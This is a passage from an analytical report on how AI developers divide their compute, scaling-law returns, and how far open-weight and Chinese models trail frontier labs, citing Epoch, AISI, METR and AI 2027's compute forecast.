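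The real figures show a similar effect. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic. If half of OpenAI's compute went to research, its research compute was about 870,000 H100e. Anthropic's would have been about 610,000 H100e if it devoted the same share to research as in early 2025, or 790,000 at its early 2026 share. In the second case, OpenAI's advantage in research compute would have been only about 10%. These numbers are rough because the shares measure money rather than chips and the estimates of total compute are uncertain.

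Anthropic may not be able to keep such a large share of its compute for research. Its purchase commitments and leases include $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile. Its third-quarter revenue, about $68 billion at an annual rate, would not quite cover these commitments if sales stopped growing. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If growth slowed much further, Anthropic would have to raise more money from investors or use more of its chips to serve customers.

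### The allocation in AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company gives customers a shrinking share of its compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's compute supplement, projects how that company would divide its chips. Dean based the starting point on OpenAI and described the shares as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of the leader's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
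|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million |

Dean's forecast that 28% of compute would go to customers in 2026 is close to the shares in Anthropic's accounts, which are at most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free access. The forecast seems to have underestimated OpenAI's share for customers, since its figure of 30% for 2025 is hard to reconcile with only half of OpenAI's spending going to research.

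The shares within research look less accurate. Dean put experiments at only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and training runs at 40%, whereas Epoch found that final training runs took less than half of research compute. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Dean counts a large training run that never leads to a release as training, while Epoch counts it as research. But if experiments already took much more than 4%, the jump to 35% in 2027 would be smaller than the table suggests.

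Customers can get more compute even as their share of it falls. Dean expects the chips serving them to increase from about 75,000 H100e in 2024 to 2 million at the end of 2027. Customers could therefore see their service improve every year while the company assigned most of its new chips to internal work.

### From chips to AI workers

Dean's best-known result is that by the end of 2027 the leader could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute. Six percent of the leader's 15 million H100e is 900,000, which Dean rounds to 1 million. Dean also assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip, with 100 times the H100's processing speed and 200 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data from memory. The company would therefore need 10,000 of these chips.

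Bandwidth matters because of how models write. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, plus a cache of intermediate results from the text that this copy has already processed. Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own cache. The speed of each copy is therefore roughly

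tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ (size of parameters + number of copies × cache per copy).

In Dean's worked example, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes (TB). One chip also holds 11 TB of caches for 440 copies, or 25 gigabytes (GB) each. The chip reads 720 TB a second, so each copy writes

720 ÷ (5 + 11) = 45 tokens per second.

A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at this speed. To make each copy faster, the company would have to run far fewer of them. If it spread the model over groups of ten chips and let only ten copies share each group, each copy would write 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading parameters for very few copies.

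For the last quarter of 2027, Dean chooses a point between these extremes, with 600,000 copies of a smaller, 2-trillion-parameter model each running at 430 tokens a second. Dean's summary gives a higher figure of a million copies. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at about 10 words a second. The copies therefore run at 43 times human speed if a token is about a word, or 32 times if it is three-quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English. The detailed projection is thus equivalent to at most 26 million people thinking at once, about half of the 50 million that the summary implies.

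Even this lower figure depends heavily on the model and the chips. The 10,000 chips read 7.2 million TB a second and produce 258 million tokens a second, or 28 GB per token. If the cache is still 25 GB per copy, the other 3 GB is each copy's share of reading the parameters. The table shows the effect of changing the model size, the chips and the cache, separately and in combination, with the speed kept at 430 tokens a second and the processing power at 1 million H100e.

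| Model size (parameters) | Chips | Cache per copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion (Dean's projection) | Specialised | 25 GB | 600,000 |
| 2 trillion | Specialised | 5 GB | 2.1 million |
| 2 trillion | Specialised | 250 GB | 66,000 |
| 10 trillion | Specialised | 25 GB | 420,000 |
| 10 trillion | Specialised | 125 GB | 120,000 |
| 2 trillion | Nvidia B200 | 25 GB | 270,000 |
| 10 trillion | Nvidia B200 | 125 GB | 53,000 |

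Making the model five times larger reduces the number of copies by only 30% if the cache stays the same size, because hundreds of copies share each reading of the parameters. If the cache grows with the model, the number falls by 80%. Replacing the specialised chips with Nvidia's B200, which has less than half as much bandwidth for the same processing power, reduces the number by 55%.

The size of the cache makes the most difference, and Dean's figure for it is optimistic. Dean assumes that each copy keeps track of 20,000 tokens in a 25 GB cache. For the 10-trillion-parameter model in the worked example, an uncompressed cache of that length would take about 250 GB even at low precision, so Dean's figure requires roughly tenfold compression. Developers compress caches in current models, sometimes by more than this. But an agent working on a large codebase may need to keep track of hundreds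 of thousands of tokens, which would offset the savings.

The number of copies can therefore vary about fortyfold with the same processing power. Even at the low end, the company would have 53,000 copies that think dozens of times faster than people, and any AI developer's research staff is far smaller than that.

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents on its main internal research platform in 2026. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or nearly six agents per employee. Dean's projection for late 2027 has 20 times as many copies. The two counts may not be comparable, since agents on a platform can spend much of their time waiting for instructions or for a program to finish, while the copies in Dean's projection write continuously.

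Running 30,000 agents probably takes a small part of Anthropic's compute. If they all wrote 50 tokens a second without a break, and each token required reading 28 to 140 GB, as in the table, they would need the memory bandwidth of about 12,000 to 58,000 H100s, or 1–5% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Real systems use their chips less efficiently, which would raise these figures, but pauses in the agents' work would lower them.

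The experiments that agents run can need far more compute than the agents themselves. Dean keeps the share for running agents at 6% because a larger workforce would leave too few chips for testing its ideas. In the last quarter of 2027, experiments take 35% of the leader's compute, or about 5.3 million H100e. That is 0.2 H100e per worker for an AI workforce equivalent to 26 million people. In 2024, by Dean's figures, about 1,000 employees shared 10,000 H100s for experiments, or 10 each. The AI workers would have about a fiftieth as much compute for experiments for the same amount of thinking, so how much they speed up research depends on how far better ideas can make up for fewer tests.

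## How much capability extra compute buys

A developer with more compute can train a bigger model or run the same model for longer on each task. The returns to extra training compute are the most thoroughly measured, and they diminish steeply. Whether the remaining advantage matters depends on how one measures capability.

### What ten times the compute does to a model's errors

A language model learns to predict text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, follows a scaling law:

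L = A·C^(−α)

L is the reducible loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The constant A sets the overall size of the loss, and α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1,070 and α = 0.155, and add an unavoidable loss of 1.7.

With this α, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)). Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70).

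For example, a model trained with 10^25 operations has a reducible loss of 0.143, and one trained with 10^26 has 0.100. The total loss falls from 1.843 to 1.800, so the bigger model assigns the correct token about 4% more probability on average. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.03.

Models with similar losses can still differ greatly in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the tokens that depend on them, but those tokens are so rare in ordinary text that learning the rules barely changes its average loss.

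### Cheap models and the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues use the scaling law to argue that models trained on a fixed budget will converge with the best ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The fixed-budget model's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier model's 14-fold.

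The frontier developer pulls ahead at first. After three years it spends about 45 times as much and its model's loss is 0.20 lower, which is close to the largest gap. After ten years it spends about 340,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. After fifteen years its budget is nearly $200 billion and the gap is 0.03. By then the frontier model has almost no reducible loss left, while the cheap model is still improving.

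The timing is much less certain than the eventual convergence. If α is 0.057, as an earlier scaling study found, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget pays to run a model nine times larger each year. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train. Market data support the claim about running models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been converging with the best models available. The evidence on training is weaker, because the gap seemed to be constant or growing when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size.

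The argument also assumes all developers train their models to predict the same human text. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. This can teach skills the text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for this kind of training. They also think it may fail in contests, where an opponent can look for situations that a slightly weaker model handles badly.

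### Where the gap closes and where it widens

In 2026, the same three researchers and two others (Fogelson and colleagues) found that whether developers' capabilities converge depends on how capability is measured. They consider two developers whose effective compute C grows at different exponential rates, and any measure P(C) that changes smoothly and never falls as C grows. If P has an upper limit, the gap in P between the developers always shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit.

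If P has no upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero only if P grows more slowly than log log C:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

This second result requires that, beyond some level of compute, the slope of P plotted against log log C either never rises or never falls. This rules out measures that alternate forever between jumps and flat stretches.

Very few measures without a limit grow as slowly as log log C. Squaring a developer's compute from 10^26 to 10^52 operations raises it only from 4.09 to 4.79. The boundary lies at log log C because taking two logarithms turns different exponential growth rates into a fixed difference. At growth rates of 3.9 and 14, the frontier developer's log C eventually becomes about 1.93 times the other developer's, so the gap in log log C settles at log 1.93, or 0.66.

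Fogelson and colleagues connect loss with useful work by treating an answer as a chain of T tokens that must all be right. The model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is the loss, and the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the failure rate is about L × T, so ten times the compute, which cuts loss by 30%, also cuts the failure rate by 30%. Similarly, if errors per step in a multi-step task fall by 30%, the time horizon rises by about 43%.

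Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute, and both amounts grow tenfold each year. The follower starts with a reducible loss of 0.143, a 10% failure rate on a benchmark and a time horizon of 10 hours. The last column shows what happens if the leader's advantage instead grows exponentially.

| Measure | Gap now | After 3 years | After 6 years | If the leader's advantage keeps multiplying |
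|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (loss on text kept out of training) | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.005 | May widen first, then closes |
| Benchmark scored from 0 to 100 | 3.0 points | 1.0 points | 0.4 points | May widen first, then closes |
| Orders of magnitude of error | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 | Widens by the same amount each year |
| Time horizon | 4.3 hours | 12.5 hours | 36.5 hours | Widens ever faster |

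Orders of magnitude of error are the number of times a developer has cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. A system that works 99% of the time scores 2, and one that works 99.9% of the time scores 3. On this measure, a leader with a constant tenfold advantage stays exactly as far ahead, even when benchmark scores have become almost identical.

Fogelson and colleagues also apply the idea to METR's data. In their stylised projection, the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months, and a fixed-budget model follows the same path at 55% of the speed. By their formulas, the horizon at the start of 2030 is about 320 hours for the frontier model and about 8 hours for the fixed-budget model. The frontier model succeeds on one-hour tasks 99% of the time, and the fixed-budget model 86% of the time. Four years later, the horizons are about 37,000 and 113 hours, but the fixed-budget model is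 less than two percentage points behind on one-hour tasks.

Whether cheap models catch up therefore depends on whether people in 2034 want one-hour tasks done or projects that would take a person 18 working years. There will probably be demand for both. The theory also doesn't predict how soon convergence will come. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, cheap models improve more slowly and the gap can persist for many years. On measures with an upper limit, the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress spreads.

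### Compute and "secret sauce"

The scaling law describes the effect compute should have when everything else stays the same. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* examines its actual effect across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Neil Thompson is an author of this paper and of both papers on cheap models, so the three are not fully independent.

The authors estimate a regression of the form

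log(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β·log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder,

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce", and the remainder covers everything particular to one model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model that scores 50% would rise to 69%, and one that scores 90% would rise to 95%. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, the developer explains 14%, and almost half remains unexplained.

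Compute is much more important at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Compute accounts for an estimated 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared progress in methods contributed only a factor of 7.5.

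The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is a reason to treat the 80–90% figure with some care. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone should have raised it by 2.9, shared methods by 0.7 and the developer's advantage by 0.3, but the model-specific term fell by 1.3. Either GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently, or the regression overstates the effect of compute at that scale. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since β is only 0.47 among the 61 largest models from major developers. With that value, compute would account for about 70% of the rise.

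Outsiders also had to estimate the training compute of GPT-4.5 and other proprietary models, though leaving out the most speculative estimates doesn't change the main result. A bigger limitation is that the study excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. With ten of them included, frontier progress depended less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor.

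The widest efficiency gap, about 61-fold, is between Nvidia and small developers. Microsoft is close behind Nvidia. The largest AI labs are much closer together. The regression's coefficients imply that Meta was about 5 times as efficient as small developers, Google 6 times, Anthropic 9 times, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times. The estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are so imprecise that these labs might have had no advantage over small developers.

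A lab with more efficient methods can make up for having less compute. OpenAI had about 2.7 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If SpaceXAI's methods were 2.7 times as efficient, the two would have had the same effective compute. Efficiency estimates for the five labs range from 5 to 13, a ratio of about 2.6.

A developer with many chips but inefficient methods is in a better position than an efficient one with few chips. It can hire its rival's researchers or copy published methods, but its rival can't copy chips. Any method it adopts also makes all its chips more productive at once. However, adopting good methods doesn't guarantee good results. The 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same company suggests that developers can't reliably repeat their own best work. A developer that puts most of its compute into one training run is therefore taking a considerable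 risk.

Better methods have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to push the best models further ahead. Among major developers, for example, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

### Buying better answers from the same model

Inference compute creates a second kind of inequality, because two customers using the same model can get different results if one pays for it to run longer. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two settings and 57 at the maximum on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from benchmarks in knowledge work, coding and science. An average task costs $1.42 and takes 3.6 minutes at low effort, compared with $6.24 and 22 minutes at the maximum, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

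Paying 4.4 times as much therefore adds 14 points. The step from low to medium provides nearly two-thirds of that gain, and customers who already use a high setting gain only two points by switching to the maximum.

The price of this kind of advantage can also fall very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Sol the same score as GPT-6 Astra, 57, at about 15% of the cost per task. That is less than a dollar, so customers could match GPT-6 Astra's most expensive setting for less than its cheapest setting cost in September. But customers with more money could also move to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores five points higher.

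A richer user can also let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real benchmarks improve more slowly because they mix easy questions with very hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the success rate after k attempts is

e^(a·k^b),

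where a and b are negative constants. The success rate approaches 100% as k grows, so on this measure a user with a slowly growing budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows quickly. The method works best when a program can check the answers, as with software tests or formal proofs. Without such a check, someone still has to pick out the right answer from the pile.

Spending more inference on any one of METR's tasks also seems to bring sharply diminishing returns. Spreading more compute over many tasks doesn't have the same limit, because a company with ten times the inference budget can run ten times as many agents at the same quality. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic advantage this brings.

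A developer can run its own models more cheaply than anyone else can. Going by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, its staff could run Claude for about a seventh of what customers paid on average. The saving is smaller when chips are scarce, because the company could otherwise sell the computing time its staff use. Still, a developer can afford to give its research agents far more computing time than most customers would pay for.

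### Scores in late 2026

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index is very small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and in November Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its own index, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

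Epoch AI finds that the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the highest score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6. Part of this gap may be because developers moved their best people and most of their compute to reasoning models. But the gap still suggests that studies that exclude reasoning models miss a large part of recent progress.

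The index allows a rough estimate of how much a compute advantage improves capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If this growth caused all of the improvement in scores, ten times the compute would raise a score by 14 points and multiply the time horizon by about seven, since the horizon has doubled every 131 days. The scaling law for loss implies an increase of only 43%.

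This large discrepancy has at least two plausible explanations. Reinforcement learning may improve performance on long tasks much more than it improves text prediction. Algorithms may also have improved faster than Genewein and colleagues assume, in which case effective compute grew more than tenfold a year and each tenfold increase produced a smaller gain. The 14-point figure is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

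Even if a tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points, compute alone would create only small gaps between the largest developers, though it could put them far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's 2.7-fold advantage over SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 would give it a lead of about 6 points, which is the width of the 90% interval around a top model's score. Its 46% advantage over Anthropic would give it a lead of about 2 points. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's effective compute would be 42 points behind.

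### The gap from human experts

An ECI score compares models with other models, so it can't show how far they are ahead of or behind human experts. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, but METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but a month later METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, has a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, the highest value on METR's chart was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR sometimes skips a model, so a newer model's absence from the chart doesn't mean that it is weaker.

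Longer tasks would help, but the time horizon still couldn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability. A task's length is the time people need to do it, so a task that no person can do has no length.

Scores on several difficult benchmarks are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but that result used software features that OpenAI designed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the benchmark's organisers use to compare models.

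Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems still struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Human experts learn from repeated practice throughout their careers, and a model that can't may fail at a job even if it passes every exam in the field. The result predates GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness may have shrunk.

Chess shows what can happen to a comparison with human experts after machines overtake them. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a better chess engine gains almost nothing against people. Engines still differ greatly from one another. In the standard model of such contests, each player has a strength, and the chance that player i beats player j is

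strength of i ÷ (strength of i + strength of j).

Suppose the odds of winning a game equal the ratio of the players' strengths, and a human champion has a strength of 1, a cheap engine 100 and an expensive one 10,000. The cheap engine beats the champion 99% of the time and the expensive one does so 99.99% of the time, so it would take thousands of games against the champion to notice the difference. Yet the expensive engine beats the cheap one 99% of the time. If AI developers' systems become this much stronger than human experts in fields such as hacking or trading, they will score nearly the same in tests against those experts, even if one would win almost every direct contest.

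## How quickly followers catch up

A developer with less compute than the leader can still reach the leader's present capability later, once better methods and cheaper chips have lowered the cost. Researchers usually measure this delay using open-weight models, which anyone can test. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Measured lags

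Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in July 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The blogger yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

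| Measure | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
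| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's index for cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

A follower's lag on an index is the time since a closed model first exceeded the follower's score. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. The first closed model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Epoch calculates it for each day of the period and takes the average.

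Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2, held the record until 5 February 2026. If Kimi K2.6 passed the test against it, Kimi K2.6's lag on release day would fall from five months to two and a half. When Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six.

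The six-month figure fits the size of the gap better. Since the best models gain about 15 points a year, the newer gap of 8 points equals 6.4 months of progress, and the earlier gap of 7 points equals at least five and a half months. Open-weight models may not have fallen further behind, because the newer gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points includes the older estimate.

Training aimed at benchmarks can make any of these lags look too short. If a follower's tuning adds three points to its score without making the model more useful elsewhere, the measured lag shrinks by 2.4 months. Private benchmarks are harder to tune for because developers can't see the questions. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some testers run open-weight models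 through hosting companies that may serve a degraded version. Epoch's lag also leaves out unreleased models, so followers are further behind the best internal models than it indicates.

AISI's results suggest that followers trail by more on long tasks. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short problems, some of which need more than ten years of human experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

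The lag in hacking skills had narrowed, since open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's tests for most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched only closed models that predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has observed. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test. Epoch's estimate for October is consistent with this.

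A model half a year behind the leaders can still be useful or dangerous. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Followers' models also tend to be cheaper. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

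Earlier lags varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, based on outside data. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year.

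### Chinese developers and open-weight developers

Chinese developers currently lag by about as much as open-weight models do, because the two groups overlap heavily. Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in Epoch's May 2026 data, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. But the two lags could soon differ if companies changed their release policies.

Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which came out on 8 April 2026 and scores 155.1. Closed models first passed that score on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model on 8 April would have been only two months behind closed models, while China's lag would have stayed the same. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models, which could lengthen the open-weight lag without any change in what Chinese developers can do.

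Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes the fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models to a fairly steady gap in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American export controls limit China's supply of chips and Chinese chipmakers can't expand quickly. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. In the longer run, China could get more chips from its own factories, from smugglers or from foreign cloud companies, so forecasts beyond a few years are much less certain.

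### A more crowded leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) finds that models are getting closer together in public rankings. It uses data from LM Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time.

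Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by an average of 53% across eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. The average gap to the 20th shrank by 61% and to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because the same companies released more models.

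Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For 12 developers, they compared each new model's gain in a category with how far its predecessor trailed the best rival. Trailing by an extra 10 points went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement (standard error about 1.2), and random noise in the ratings doesn't seem to explain the relationship. In their mathematical model, gaps eventually vanish if extra investment brings diminishing returns and developers keep improving in proportion to how far they trail.

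Customers have also spread their use across more AI developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, the effective number of AI developers in use, which gives much less weight to those with tiny shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of use, so a follower can win customers without catching up completely.

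The narrowing on LM Arena may overstate how fast rivals are catching up. As more models enter a ranking, the scores in 10th and 50th place move closer to the top score even if nobody improves faster. People may also find it hard to tell which of two good answers is better. These two effects could explain why the gaps on LM Arena more than halved while the gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch's index, which includes very hard problems, stayed about the same. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition for a high ranking caused the convergence.

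### How followers save compute

A method that makes everyone's compute twice as productive leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged. A follower can narrow the gap only with efficiency gains that the leader can't fully match.

Published methods save followers much of the search for ideas that work. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models were possible, several developers built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. Rivals can learn even from a leader that publishes very little, because they can see from a successful product which direction is worth pursuing. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

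The follower still needs compute to find out which details matter and to train its own model. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to make progress. Leaders can also copy open-weight developers' methods, and they may benefit more from the same method because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that in small training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design for the same result. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needs 26 times less.

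Researchers who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Their new company can then avoid spending compute on the same failures, but it must still pay for its own training runs. Staff also move towards the leaders, who can offer more money and more chips. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

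Cheaper chips reduce the cost of matching an old model, but not the amount of compute needed, and they help followers catch up only slowly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, it takes almost seven years before a fixed budget buys ten times as much. Cheaper chips also let the leader buy more compute with the same budget.

Distillation probably helps followers the most. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which saves much of the work of creating good training data. DeepSeek-R1 can be distilled into a smaller model with only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers in this way, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

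The savings depend on how much of the stronger model's ability the follower wants. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into several smaller models. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. A follower that tests its model only on mathematics could overestimate how far it has caught up.

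Epoch roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but less than tenfold. The follower still has to train a base model on ordinary text and then, for strong reasoning, train it further with reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores may also overstate a distilled model's abilities. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in the hacking tests.

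A follower can also buy access to a stronger model and use it to write code or plan experiments. This saves researchers' time, but the follower needs its own chips to run those experiments, and it pays much more than the leader does for the same help.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would save the follower the entire training run. The weights of the 10-trillion-parameter model in Dean's example take up 5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 11 hours. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's inference compute could run only about a tenth as many copies. It would also need research compute to build a successor, and it couldn't learn from the weights alone how the leader had trained the model. Without further thefts or research of its own, it would fall behind again.

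Epoch thinks copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage at the frontier. It doesn't rule out that they could, particularly after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### Catch-up algorithmic progress

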